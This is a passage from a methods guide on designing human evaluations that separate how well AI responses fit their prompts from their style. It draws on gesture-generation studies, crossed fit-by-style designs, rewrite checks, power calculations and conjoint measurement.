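|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 1118 | 73.9% |
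| Seamless | 1112 | 75.1% |
| ConvoFusion | 1084 | 49.5% |
| RAG-Gesture | 1066 | 49.1% |
| HoloGest | 1064 | 60.0% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1056 | 57.3% |
| AMUSE | 818 | 51.8% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 684 | 60.9% |

Among the original six systems, the rankings for realism and fit are nearly reversed at the extremes. ConvoFusion looked the most realistic, but raters thought its gestures suited a random sentence as well as the right one. DiffuseStyleGesture had the highest score for fit, but it would beat human recordings on realism only about 8% of the time.

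These results contradict much of what the systems' developers had published. Five of the six had reported that their systems' gestures fit the speech nearly as well as human gestures did, or better. RAG-Gesture's developers, for example, found that raters preferred its output to real gestures 44.6% of the time. Nagy and colleagues argue that realistic motion inflated the scores for fit in the earlier studies.

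Another possible explanation is that some systems got worse when their developers adapted them to the new data. Semantic Gesticulator's developers removed the component that retrieves meaningful gestures, so its score is not a fair test of the published system. But RAG-Gesture had been trained on this dataset from the start and needed no such changes, so its fall from near-human to chance is better evidence that the earlier method was at fault.

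Nagy and colleagues concluded from the first six systems that the field had a very long way to go. Seamless, however, which was not trained on this dataset, has scores statistically indistinguishable from those of human recordings on both measures. The researchers call this a breakthrough but caution that the recordings have flaws and that some actors gestured more expressively than others.

They also asked raters to tick the reasons for each choice. Raters ticked rhythm and timing far more often than emphasis, meaning or emotion. They may be wrong about their reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were about what had influenced their ratings. Still, their answers suggest that a system could match the human score largely by moving at the right moments, without making gestures that convey what the speaker means.

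### One response under two prompts

To use this method for text, researchers can treat the prompt as the speech and the response as the motion. They show raters the same response under the prompt it answers and under another prompt. Because the response doesn't change, its length, tone and formatting cannot make it generally more attractive in one pairing than in the other. If raters find it too long for one prompt but not for the other, that is a difference in fit.

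Raters could see both prompts at once and choose which one the response fits better, as in the gesture studies. But with text, they may just look for matching words. Alternatively, each rater could see only one pairing and rate how well the response suits the prompt. Pairing each of two prompts with each of the two responses written for them gives a crossed design with four cells.

Suppose prompt A asks how to grow basil on a windowsill and prompt B asks how to grow it in a garden. Response a was written for A and response b for B, and raters score each pairing from 1 to 7. The average ratings below are invented.

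| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Prompt B | 4.5 | 5.0 |

An ordinary evaluation would include only the two true pairings, Aa and Bb. Response a scores 6.0 and response b scores 5.0, so a seems to suit its prompt better by one point.

The other two cells suggest otherwise. Moving response a from its own prompt to the wrong one lowers its rating by 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5 points, and moving response b lowers its rating by 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5 points. Fit therefore raises both ratings by the same amount. Response a's one-point lead comes from general appeal, since it remains when both responses are under the wrong prompt (4.5 against 3.5).

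Comparing the two responses under a single prompt, as GENEA 2022 did with motion, mixes fit with appeal. Under prompt A, response a leads by 2.5 points (1.5 for fit plus 1 for appeal). Under prompt B, response b leads by 0.5 (1.5 for fit minus 1 for appeal). The two leads again average 1.5, so the researcher can recover the value of fit, but only by running both comparisons.

This calculation assumes that raters are equally generous under both prompts. They might instead give every response half a point more under B, perhaps because gardening outdoors seems an easier subject. Without that bonus, the bottom row would be 4.0 and 4.5. Fit would then add 2.0 points to response a's rating and 1.0 to response b's, and a's general appeal would be only half a point higher than b's. The average value of fit would still be 1.5.

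Four cells cannot distinguish these two accounts. They give a sound estimate of the average value of fit, but to tell which response fits its own prompt better, researchers also need to know how the prompts themselves affect ratings. They can test this by adding several responses that suit neither prompt, such as advice on growing tomatoes, and checking whether they score higher under B. In a larger study, researchers can follow Nagy and colleagues and use every prompt equally often as the match and the mismatch, so that prompts that attract higher ratings don't raise the overall result.

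The table doesn't separate two possible sources of general appeal. Raters may be crediting response a for its polish even though the question was about fit, which would be contamination. Or response a may contain watering advice that really helps people who grow basil outdoors. Either would raise its score under the wrong prompt.

### Choosing the wrong prompt

The size of the fit effect depends on which wrong prompt the researcher picks, just as it depended on the choice of question in Rogers and Norton's debate studies. Text researchers have three main options. The examples below use a recipe for mushroom lasagne with cheese sauce, written in response to "Suggest a vegetarian dinner for six."

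| Wrong prompt | Example | What raters need to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Random | "How does a heat pump work?" | The subject is wrong |
| Same topic | "Suggest a quick breakfast for two." | The meal and number of people are wrong |
| Minimally edited | "Suggest a vegan dinner for six." | The sauce contains cheese |

Random prompts are easy to produce by shuffling a list, and they work well for checking whether raters are paying attention, which is how Hosking and colleagues used them. They work poorly for comparing competent systems, because the test can't rank the systems if they all score 99%.

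Mismatched responses are harder to detect when the prompts share a topic, but the difficulty varies. Two questions about dinner may call for nearly the same answer or for very different ones. To compare systems fairly, researchers should use the same pairs of prompts for all of them. Otherwise a system may score higher only because its mismatches were easier to detect.

Minimal edits to a prompt give the most control, since the researcher knows exactly which requirement changed. They also need the most checking, because the same response can fit both versions. For example, a recipe for lentil curry without dairy would suit both a vegetarian prompt and a vegan one, so raters would be right to call a tie.

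Sometimes a response to one prompt also satisfies the other, but not the reverse. A vegan recipe satisfies a request for a vegetarian dinner, but a vegetarian recipe may not satisfy a request for a vegan one. Suppose half the responses in a study are cheese lasagnes written for the vegetarian prompt and half are lentil curries written for the vegan prompt. Perfect raters would choose the right prompt for every lasagne and declare a tie for every curry, so the matched preference rate would be 75%, with ties counted as half. A researcher who expected 100% would wrongly blame the raters or the responses. It is better to edit a requirement so that satisfying one version rules out the other, for example by asking for an explanation of vaccines for a seven-year-old and then for a medical student. Responses that experts have written or checked can set a realistic upper limit, as the human recordings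 do for gestures.

Researchers can combine this with the method of the 2023 partner study and change only one part of a longer input. They could keep a user's latest question but replace the earlier conversation, have the system answer both versions, and show raters both answers in the original conversation. If raters preferred the answer to the original version, that would mean the system had made good use of what the user said earlier. Unlike showing one response under two prompts, this method doesn't hold the response's wording fixed.

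All these choices affect the score, so a matched preference rate means little without a description of the mismatches. Researchers who evaluate text often leave out such details. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how computational linguists use human raters to evaluate long texts, manually checked 284 papers and found widespread gaps in reporting that made it unclear what the studies had measured and how.

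### Shared words and universal answers

Many responses begin by repeating the request. If the lasagne recipe opens with "Here is a vegetarian dinner for six", raters can match it to the right prompt without reading the recipe. A system that repeated every request and then gave useless advice could score close to 100%.

Researchers can check whether raters could be relying on shared vocabulary by having a simple program choose the prompt that shares more words with the response. If the program and the raters are both right 95% of the time, the raters' score is no evidence that they judged anything beyond vocabulary. Researchers can then keep only the pairs that the program gets wrong or cannot decide, or they can cut the opening sentence from the response. The cut may make the response worse, but it does so equally under both prompts, so the comparison remains fair.

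Responses that suit every prompt cause the opposite problem. Nagy and colleagues point out that a system whose gestures fit any speech well would score close to chance. Rhythmic gestures partly fit this description, because people move in several rhythms at once, but a gesture that depicts a particular object is much more specific.

"Which version of the software are you using?" may be the best possible reply to hundreds of vague requests for technical help. If raters give it 6 out of 7 under both its own prompt and another, the difference is zero. An empty reply that gets 2 under both prompts also has a difference of zero. Asking raters to choose which prompt a reply fits better can't distinguish these two replies, but ratings can if the researcher reports them along with the difference.

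For the same reason, a higher fit effect doesn't always mean a more useful system. Suppose one system's responses average 5.0 under their own prompts and 2.0 under the wrong ones, while another's average 6.0 and 5.0. The first has a fit effect of 3.0 and the second has one of 1.0. If the ratings for the true pairings are accurate, the second system is better for users, because its responses suit their requests better, even though they also suit other people's. If polish has inflated those ratings, the first system may be better. The researcher has to vary the polish as well as the prompt to find out which system is better.

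## Building and running a study that crosses fit with style

To vary polish as well as fit, a researcher needs responses to each prompt that cover every combination of the two. Three levels of fit and three of style make nine responses per prompt. (RM-Bench, a test for reward models, crosses correctness with three styles in much the same way.)

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet? I have no vinegar, and guests arrive in an hour." The researcher first decides what the response will say at each level of fit.

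| Fit | Content of the response |
|---|---|
| High | Blot the wine, then dab on cold water and dish soap |
| Medium | Blot the wine, then dab on cold water and vinegar |
| Low | Soak the shirt in cold water, then put it in the washing machine |

The researcher then writes each of these in clumsy, plain and polished English. The high and medium responses differ by one ingredient, so the researcher can easily match their writing quality within each style. The step from high to medium may not be the same size as the step from medium to low, so the analysis should treat the levels as three categories and not as points on a scale.

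### Lowering fit

The medium-fit response ignores a constraint, and the low-fit one answers a related but different question. A response can also miss the user's purpose without breaking an explicit rule. For example, advice to leave baking soda on the stain overnight is useless to someone whose guests arrive in an hour.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, used neighbouring questions to build a test for AI judges. For 134 of their 419 pairs, they searched a dataset for the instruction most similar to the original, excluding near-duplicates, and used a response to that instruction as the bad answer. They usually took the bad answer from a stronger writer so that it would look better than the good one. This makes the test hard, but it always sets fit against polish. In a grid, the same writer should produce the responses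 at every level of fit.

They also asked GPT-4 directly for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or incorrect. Most of the results were either correct or obviously wrong. Newer models may do better, but having a model answer a different question well is still simpler than asking it for a flawed answer to the original one.

Dropped constraints are easier to check, though the checks can still miss errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a part of RewardBench 2, another test for reward models, that adds a constraint to each prompt and includes one response that meets it and three that don't. Programs and people checked every item, yet some labels are wrong. For example, one prompt requires the word "aside" in the fifteenth sentence. The response labeled correct has the word in the wrong place, while one labeled incorrect has it as the fifteenth item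 of a list.

A researcher can create a response that misses the user's purpose by using one written for a different purpose. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) used scenarios in which a speaker comments on someone's performance and wants to be informative, kind or both. Raters chose between responses that matched the speaker's goal and responses that didn't. The topic stays the same, so raters can't spot the mismatch from a few keywords. But kindness is partly a matter of tone, so this method would not work in a study that also varies tone as a style factor.

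Whatever the method, researchers should choose the pairs before they see any ratings. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), participants picked the response that recognised what the user was implying in 67.6% of 290 choices. The researchers acknowledge that this figure doesn't estimate how often people would prefer such responses in general, because they had selected the pairs using the results of an earlier experiment.

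### Changing style

Formatting is the easiest style factor to control, because a program can add or remove bold type and headings without changing the wording. *ReFormBench* (2026) lists 66 formatting features with criteria for identifying each one, which researchers can use to define the levels of this factor. Turning prose into bullet points takes more care, since it tends to remove words like "because" and "however" that show how the points are connected.

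To vary fluency, researchers can introduce errors that leave the meaning clear. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether email assistants can handle the same request written in different styles. One version had scrambled word order and systematic grammatical errors. When they used a program to convert requests into different dialects, they hid names, addresses and times from it and restored them afterwards.

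Tone is more troublesome to vary because making a response sound confident often means replacing "may" with "will", which changes the claim. Hosking and colleagues varied tone through the instructions they gave the model that wrote the responses. It is safer to vary greetings, contractions and word choice, and to keep expressions of certainty the same.

Length can't be varied on its own, because a longer version must add information, repeat itself, or use more words to say the same thing. New information may help the user, while repetition and wordiness may make the response more tedious to read. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) defines a minimal sufficient answer as one that would lose correctness or clarity if anything were removed, which makes it a good short version. Researchers can compare it with two long versions, one with useful detail and one with padding. If raters prefer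 both long versions to the short one, they probably like length itself, but if they prefer only the detailed one, they probably like the detail.

Another option is to select existing texts of similar length. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) compared fact-checking articles by journalists and AI models in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*. They asked the models for about 800 words, but the AI articles averaged 335 and the journalists' averaged 765. They therefore used only human articles of 250 to 400 words, which brought the averages to 351 and 334. These were unusually short articles for journalists, though, and may have been unusual in other ways.

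### What goes wrong in rewrites

A hundred prompts with nine responses each make 900 texts, so researchers usually have a language model write the style versions. Models often change the content as well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of which features sway reward models, gives an example in which a short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The lengthened answer adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that their cortisol levels will fall. Someone who prefers the longer answer may prefer it for that information rather than for its length.

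Rewrites can also lose qualifications. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had AI models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready". A model told to correct only the grammar removed "perhaps", added a condition about production costs, and reversed the comparison so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. The model had also been given an expert's comments on the draft, which may have encouraged some of these changes, but none of them corrects grammar.

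A rewrite with the right content may still read as AI-written. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* that one AI detector flagged 98.5% of texts by models trained to be assistants, but only 9.2% of texts by the same models before that training. Readers may like this style, as *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that people tended to prefer model-improved scientific texts to the originals, especially for clarity and excitement. If a study compares original responses with rewritten ones, part of any preference for the rewrites may therefore be for rewriting in general.

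### Manipulation checks

A manipulation check is a separate measurement of whether an edit changed what it was meant to change and nothing else. Chen and colleagues put each rewritten request through up to four checks. A program checked that all numbers and protected details were still there. AI judges decided whether the request still asked for the same thing, whether it had the intended style and, for some styles, whether a person might plausibly have typed it. To see how clear these questions were, two of the researchers labelled 120 requests. They agreed on the meaning every time, on the style 82.5% of the time and on naturalness 80% of the time.

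Answers usually make more claims than requests do, so their meaning is harder to check. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that human annotators often disagree about whether a rewritten scientific claim still means the same thing.

AI judges can be too lenient if they are asked only about overall meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed one expression in each of 80 passages, for example from "often" to "always". Four AI judges compared the altered passage with the original, first with everything else unchanged and then with the surrounding sentences reworded. The rewording made them wrongly approve the altered passage more often, by 23 to 60 percentage points depending on the judge. One judge noticed a change from "often" to "always" and approved the passage anyway, calling the shift minor. (Some of the rewording probably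 changed the meaning further. In a review of 24 rewrites, 20 showed a possible shift beyond the planted one.)

Kaliutau then gave the judges a checklist with instructions to examine every claim, qualification, negation and expression of frequency. Wrong approvals fell by 24 to 76 points. Three judges now approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80. A checklist can also make a judge too strict. One judge rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from the original only in their heading, and Kaliutau did not test how many accurate paraphrases the judges would reject when using the checklist.

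People can make the same comparison claim by claim.

1. List each claim in the source separately, with its qualifications.
2. Mark each one as present, missing or changed in the rewrite.
3. List the claims in the rewrite and look for each one in the source, to find additions.
4. Correct the rewrite or discard it.

The third step catches differences in content that are easy to miss. If the polished carpet advice is to blot the wine with "a clean white cloth", it contains two instructions that the plain version lacks.

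The researcher must also confirm that the levels of the grid differ as planned. For style, a separate group can rate the responses without seeing the prompts. Their ratings should rise from clumsy to polished and stay about the same at every level of fit. Fit is harder to check, because a general rating of fit may itself depend on style, which is the effect the main study tests. Experts should instead answer narrow questions, such as "Does this method need vinegar?"

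### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to cancel some of the side effects of rewriting. They wanted to know how much an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, changes a reward model's score. The obvious method is to have a language model add or remove the attribute and compare the result with the original. RATE has the model rewrite the response a second time to reverse the change, and compares the two rewrites with each other. For a response y that has the attribute, the estimate is

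effect = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

Here R is the score, x is the prompt, Re(y, 0) is the response rewritten without the attribute, and the outer Re(…, 1) puts the attribute back. If the original lacks the attribute, the model adds it and then removes it. The researcher averages these differences over many responses.

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that should have no effect: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When the model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. When the model rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so RATE's estimate was correctly zero.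 Over the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero.

One of the correction's two assumptions is that the side effects are the same, on average, whichever way the rewrite goes. That is reasonable for typos, which the model nearly always corrects. It is less reasonable for length, because a model may add claims when it lengthens a response and cut them when it shortens one. Comparing two rewrites doesn't remove that difference in content, so researchers who use RATE still need to compare the claims.

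Some evidence suggests that it matters whether an edit adds or removes a behaviour. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had a model add a behaviour to one response and remove it from another, then checked whether a reward model's scores moved as predicted. In one test, the scores did so for 65% of additions and 59% of removals. The model making the edits may have been better at adding than removing, or the reward model may have responded more to additions.

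The other assumption is that side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. If typos lower the score of a formal response more than that of a casual one, for example, the effect of formality will differ between texts with and without typos. RATE then gives the effect for the cleaned-up text, which may differ from the effect in the original.

Some attributes also don't apply to every text. When the model had to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, it wrote a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases and avoided datasets where they were common.

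RATE was designed for reward models, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also showed people pairs made this way, with 100 pairs for each feature and three judgements per pair. The simplest way to apply the idea in a grid is to rewrite every response the same number of times, including the plain ones. The researcher can add the untouched original as a tenth response to see whether rewriting alone changes the ratings. Chen and colleagues similarly compared original requests with plain rewrites. Only one of 12 differences was statistically significant, and it came from shortening instructions that were already short.

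### Ratings, choices and questions

Ratings suit a grid because every response gets its own score. Raters often find it easier to choose between two responses, but the nine responses in a three-by-three grid make 36 pairs. Nine pairs differ only in fit, and nine differ only in style. In another nine, one response has better fit and the other has better style. In the last nine, one response is better on both, so choosing it doesn't show whether fit or style mattered. These are the pairs to drop if the budget is tight.

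Grids also grow quickly as researchers add factors. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) studied four features of care robots with three levels each, giving 81 possible designs. Each of 55 people made eight choices between AI-generated pictures, and the study used only some of the possible designs and pairs. Such a fractional design can estimate the average effect of each feature with fewer trials, but Brauner cautions that the study was too small to examine interactions. Researchers who want to know whether style changes the effect of fit should keep every combination of those two factors and cut back on the others.

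The wording of the question matters as much as the format. Asking "Which response is better?" encourages raters to combine fit and style again. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test for AI judges, includes a prompt that asks which assistant "follows the user's instructions better" and tells the judge not to be influenced by length. Similar instructions to ignore a feature didn't work well on the human raters in GENEA 2020. Another *IF-RewardBench* prompt asks the judge whether the response follows each of the user's constraints. This leaves less room for polish to affect the answer, but it can miss an unstated purpose, such as having a clean carpet before the guests arrive.

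Researchers can test the wording by giving half the raters a general question and the other half a question about fit. If style affects both groups' answers equally, the question about fit hasn't helped.

### Assigning responses to raters

A rater who sees the same cleaning advice in clumsy and then polished English will probably guess what the study is about. Each rater should therefore see only one response, or one pair, for each prompt. With nine versions, the researcher prepares nine lists. List 1 has prompt 1 in version 1, prompt 2 in version 2, and so on, while list 2 has prompt 1 in version 2 and prompt 2 in version 3. With 18 prompts, every rater judges two responses in each version. Each rater contributes equally to all nine averages, so a generous or harsh rater doesn't favour any version.

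Each rater should see the prompts in a separate random order, since people get tired and their standards drift. Tiredness also limits how much one person can rate. Zhou and colleagues gave each participant only five pairs of articles. When raters compare two responses side by side, each response should appear on the left as often as on the right.

They also rejected anyone who spent five minutes or less reading. Such checks catch people who click through at random, but not people who have a chatbot do the work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected chatbot use in under 10% of survey responses from the recruitment platform Prolific and over 80% from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm their suspicions, and collected the data in mid-2025, before AI agents that can use a web browser were widely available. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language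 Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of data-quality checks.

Researchers disagree about how common such respondents are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that contamination of surveys is real but argue that Westwood overstates the threat from AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found little sign of chatbots so far, though two of the study's authors work for Prolific. The risk is a particular problem here because chatbots' style preferences differ from people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges preferred the more flattering of two responses about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

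Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including open-ended attention checks. Blocking copy and paste, however, reduced data quality on Mechanical Turk. Researchers should also set exclusion rules in advance. They should not exclude participants for preferring a polished response that fits badly, because that preference is what the study is meant to measure.

Whether to recruit experts depends on the study's purpose. A study of the votes that train chatbots should use raters who resemble the people who cast those votes. Experts are more useful for checking facts and confirming the levels of fit. Zeng and colleagues' results are weak evidence for using experts. They report 94% agreement between experts on their pairs, compared with 66% and 63% between annotators on two older datasets, but they deliberately kept only pairs in which one response was objectively better.

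### Prompts are a sample too

Suppose 1,000 people compare two responses to the carpet question and 60% prefer the polished one. This is good evidence about those two responses, but the preference for polish may not hold for questions about tax or poetry, and recruiting another 1,000 people wouldn't show whether it does.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Language researchers would test many people on a small set of words and calculate how likely the result was to recur with new people, but not with new words. They still drew conclusions about language in general. To justify those conclusions, they would have needed to treat the words, like the people, as a random sample.

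The number of prompts also limits precision. If the effect of polish varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average effect across ten prompts has a standard error of at least 10/√10 = 3.2 points, however many people take part. With 100 prompts, this minimum falls to 1 point.

Analysts allow for this in different ways. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) adjusted its standard errors because each participant made several choices. This accounts for differences between people but not between the conversations they compared. Zhou and colleagues used a statistical model that let both participants and pairs of articles differ in their average rating. The model for a grid must also let the *effects* of fit and style differ between prompts. Chen and colleagues used a simpler method. They recalculated their results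 on 10,000 random resamples of their test items to see how much the results varied.

The rewrites in a study are also a sample of those that could have been written. Brauner used one picture of each robot, so an odd detail in a picture affected everyone who saw it and could be mistaken for an effect of the robot's design. Brauner suggests generating several pictures per design and assigning them at random. Researchers can likewise prepare two or three rewrites for each cell and assign them at random.

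### How many judgements

Suppose raters choose the better-fitting of two equally polished responses with probability p, and the researcher wants to tell p apart from 50%. The usual standards are a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If every judgement is independent, the number needed is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

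The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For p = 55%, the formula gives (0.980 + 0.418)² / 0.0025, or about 780 judgements. For p = 60%, it gives about 195. Halving the difference from 50% quadruples the number of judgements.

Detecting an interaction between fit and style takes many judgements. If raters choose the better-fitting response 55% of the time when both responses are polished and 50% of the time when both are clumsy, detecting that difference takes about 1,565 judgements of polished pairs and as many of clumsy pairs. That total is four times the number needed to detect a 55% preference.

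Judgements by the same rater are not independent, and neither are judgements about the same prompt. If each rater makes m judgements and each prompt receives k, and no rater sees a prompt twice, the researcher must multiply the number of judgements by

1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ + (k − 1)ρ₂

where ρ₁ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater and ρ₂ is the correlation between two judgements about the same prompt. With 20 judgements per rater and ρ₁ = 0.05, sharing raters alone nearly doubles the requirement, from 780 to about 1,520.

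Sharing prompts can reduce statistical power much more. If ρ₂ is also 0.05, the true preference rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The numbers needed to detect a 55% preference are as follows.

| Prompts | Judgements needed | Judgements per prompt | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,840 | 9 | 92 |
| 100 | 2,430 | 24 | 122 |
| 50 | 6,740 | 135 | 337 |
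| 39 or fewer | no number is enough | – | – |

There is a minimum number of prompts because k grows with the total number of judgements. Below about 39 prompts (780 × 0.05), extra judgements add too little new information to reach the target. These correlations are assumptions, and a pilot study can provide better estimates.

With a full grid, going from 100 prompts to 200 saves about 590 judgements but requires writing another 900 responses and checking the claims in each one.

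## Measuring how far style leaks into judgements of fit

Suppose raters see two answers to the carpet question that give the same advice, one in clumsy English and one in polished English, and have to say which suits the request better. If they judged only fit, each answer would win half the time. If the polished one wins 73% of the time, style is affecting their judgements of fit. The researcher can't tell from that figure alone whether polish only settles ties or can also make up for a missed constraint. To find out, they have to measure the effects of style and fit in the same units.

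Conjoint measurement is a method for doing this. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out its theory in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), and vision researchers later turned it into a practical way to estimate how much one attribute contaminates judgements of another. (Market researchers use a related technique, conjoint analysis, to work out which features of a product buyers want.)

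### What an additive scale requires

Physicists can measure weight because two lumps of clay together weigh the sum of their weights. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, explain that psychologists have no similar way to combine two impressions, which once led people to argue that psychologists could only rank them. Luce and Tukey proved that rankings can be enough for measurement if they cover the combinations of two factors. When the ranking of the cells in a crossed table meets certain conditions, the cells fit an additive model, which means there is a scale on which each cell's value is an amount for its row plus an amount for its column.

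One condition is that the better level of one factor stays better at every level of the other. If raters rank the high-fit answer above the medium-fit one when both are clumsily written, they must also do so when both are polished. Another condition, double cancellation, concerns trade-offs between the factors, and testing it requires at least three levels of each. In the invented ranking below, 9 marks the answer that raters thought suited the request best and 1 the worst.

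| | Clumsy | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fit | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Medium fit | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Low fit | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Better fit always wins within a column and better style always wins within a row, so the ranking meets the simpler condition. To test double cancellation, write f for the amount that a level of fit adds and s for the amount that a level of style adds. The medium-fit clumsy answer (3) ranks above the low-fit plain one (2), and the high-fit plain answer (8) ranks above the medium-fit polished one (7). On an additive scale, this means that

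f(medium) + s(clumsy) > f(low) + s(plain)

f(high) + s(plain) > f(medium) + s(polished)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides, f(medium) and s(plain), leaves

f(high) + s(clumsy) > f(low) + s(polished)

But in the table the high-fit clumsy answer has rank 4 and the low-fit polished one has rank 5. No amounts for fit and style can produce this ranking. Stretching or squeezing parts of the scale wouldn't help, because that changes the distances between the answers but not their order.

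For larger tables, Perline and colleagues describe checking every set of three rows and three columns and calculating what share of the testable sets fail. A five-by-five table contains 100 such sets. Passing every check doesn't guarantee that a table is additive.

Real rankings also contain errors. If a few raters had chosen differently, ranks 4 and 5 might have swapped and the violation would have disappeared. Luce and Tukey's theory provides no way to distinguish such an accident from a real violation. Perline and colleagues therefore favour a probabilistic model. They show that the Rasch model, which gives the probability that a person will answer a test question correctly, is a form of conjoint measurement in which the two factors are the person's ability and the question's easiness.

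One study compared the Rasch model with a program that assumes no particular formula and searches for the order-preserving transformation that makes the data most nearly additive. The data were records of 490 released prisoners, scored on nine yes-or-no items such as recent employment. The two methods' estimates correlated at 0.997 for people and 0.985 for items. But a further test found that the relative easiness of six of the nine items differed between people with low and high total scores, which an additive model rules out. So two methods that both look for an additive scale can agree closely even when the data aren't quite additive.

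### Allowing for noise

The version that vision researchers use, maximum-likelihood conjoint measurement, predicts choices between two items. Applied to text, it assumes that a rater's impression of how well an answer suits the request is the sum of a value f for its level of fit and a value s for its level of style. The rater compares the impressions of answers A and B, with some random error ε:

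Δ = [f(A) + s(A)] − [f(B) + s(B)] + ε

The error follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The rater chooses A whenever Δ is above zero, so

P(A beats B) = Φ( [f(A) + s(A) − f(B) − s(B)] / σ )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. It is 50% at z = 0 and 84% at z = 1.

As with Bradley-Terry scores, only differences matter, so the analyst can set the lowest level of each factor to zero. The analyst also sets σ to 1, which makes the rater's noise the unit of measurement, and then finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Knoblauch, Tandeau and Maloney (2009) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Conjoint Measurement in R* that this is a standard regression for two-way choices with a probit link, which means that the normal curve converts score differences into choice probabilities. Replacing the normal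 curve with a logistic one would give the Bradley-Terry model, with each answer's score split into a part for fit and a part for style.

The style values measure contamination only if the question was about fit. If researchers ask half the raters which answer is better and the other half which fits better, they can also use the model to estimate how much the narrower question helps. For example, if polish affects choices 60% as much as fit does under the first question and 25% as much under the second, the narrower question has removed more than half of polish's relative effect.

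### Glossy surfaces look bumpier

Ho, Landy and Maloney (2007) developed this method in *Conjoint Measurement of Gloss and Surface Texture* to study how a surface's gloss affects judgements of its bumpiness, and the reverse. They rendered surfaces with five levels of bumpiness and five of gloss, giving 25 combinations. For each combination they made four surfaces with different random bumps, so that observers would be less able to rely on the pattern of a particular surface.

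On each trial, an observer saw one surface for 400 milliseconds, then another after a short gap, and pressed a key to say which looked bumpier. The 25 combinations form 300 different pairs, plus 25 that pair a combination with itself. Each observer judged all 325 pairs three times, making 975 choices. Six observers judged bumpiness, and another six judged gloss.

Each observer first took a screening test of 50 pairs of surfaces that differed only in the attribute they were judging. Ho and colleagues excluded one person who got fewer than 90% right. The test checked the simpler of the two conditions for an additive scale, since an observer who can't order equally glossy surfaces by bumpiness has no consistent scale of bumpiness for gloss to affect.

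Most observers could not ignore the other attribute. On average, greater gloss raised judged bumpiness by up to 11% of the range that the five levels of bumpiness produced. Greater bumpiness raised judged gloss by up to 27% of the corresponding range for gloss. Both figures are contamination ratios:

contamination ratio = effect of the attribute raters should ignore, over its range / effect of the attribute they are judging, over its range

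This ratio doesn't depend on how consistent the raters are. If σ doubles, every estimated value halves and the ratio stays the same. Percentages of choices, by contrast, all move towards 50% as raters become less consistent.

The ratio depends on which levels of each attribute the study includes. If Ho and colleagues had added glossier surfaces, the 11% would probably have risen and the 27% fallen, because gloss is in the numerator of the first and the denominator of the second. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't establish that people are worse at judging gloss than bumpiness. We also can't tell from the ratio alone whether the irrelevant attribute changes what people perceive or only how they answer. That requires other kinds of experiment.

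Contamination can also be negative. Hansmann-Roth and Mamassian (2017), in *A Glossy Simultaneous Contrast*, crossed gloss with lightness, from dark to light grey. Lighter surfaces looked less glossy, by an average of 32% of the gloss range, and glossier surfaces looked darker, by 12% of the lightness range. Style could also lower ratings of fit, for example if raters distrust an answer that sounds like advertising. The model allows for this because its style values can rise or fall from one level to the next.

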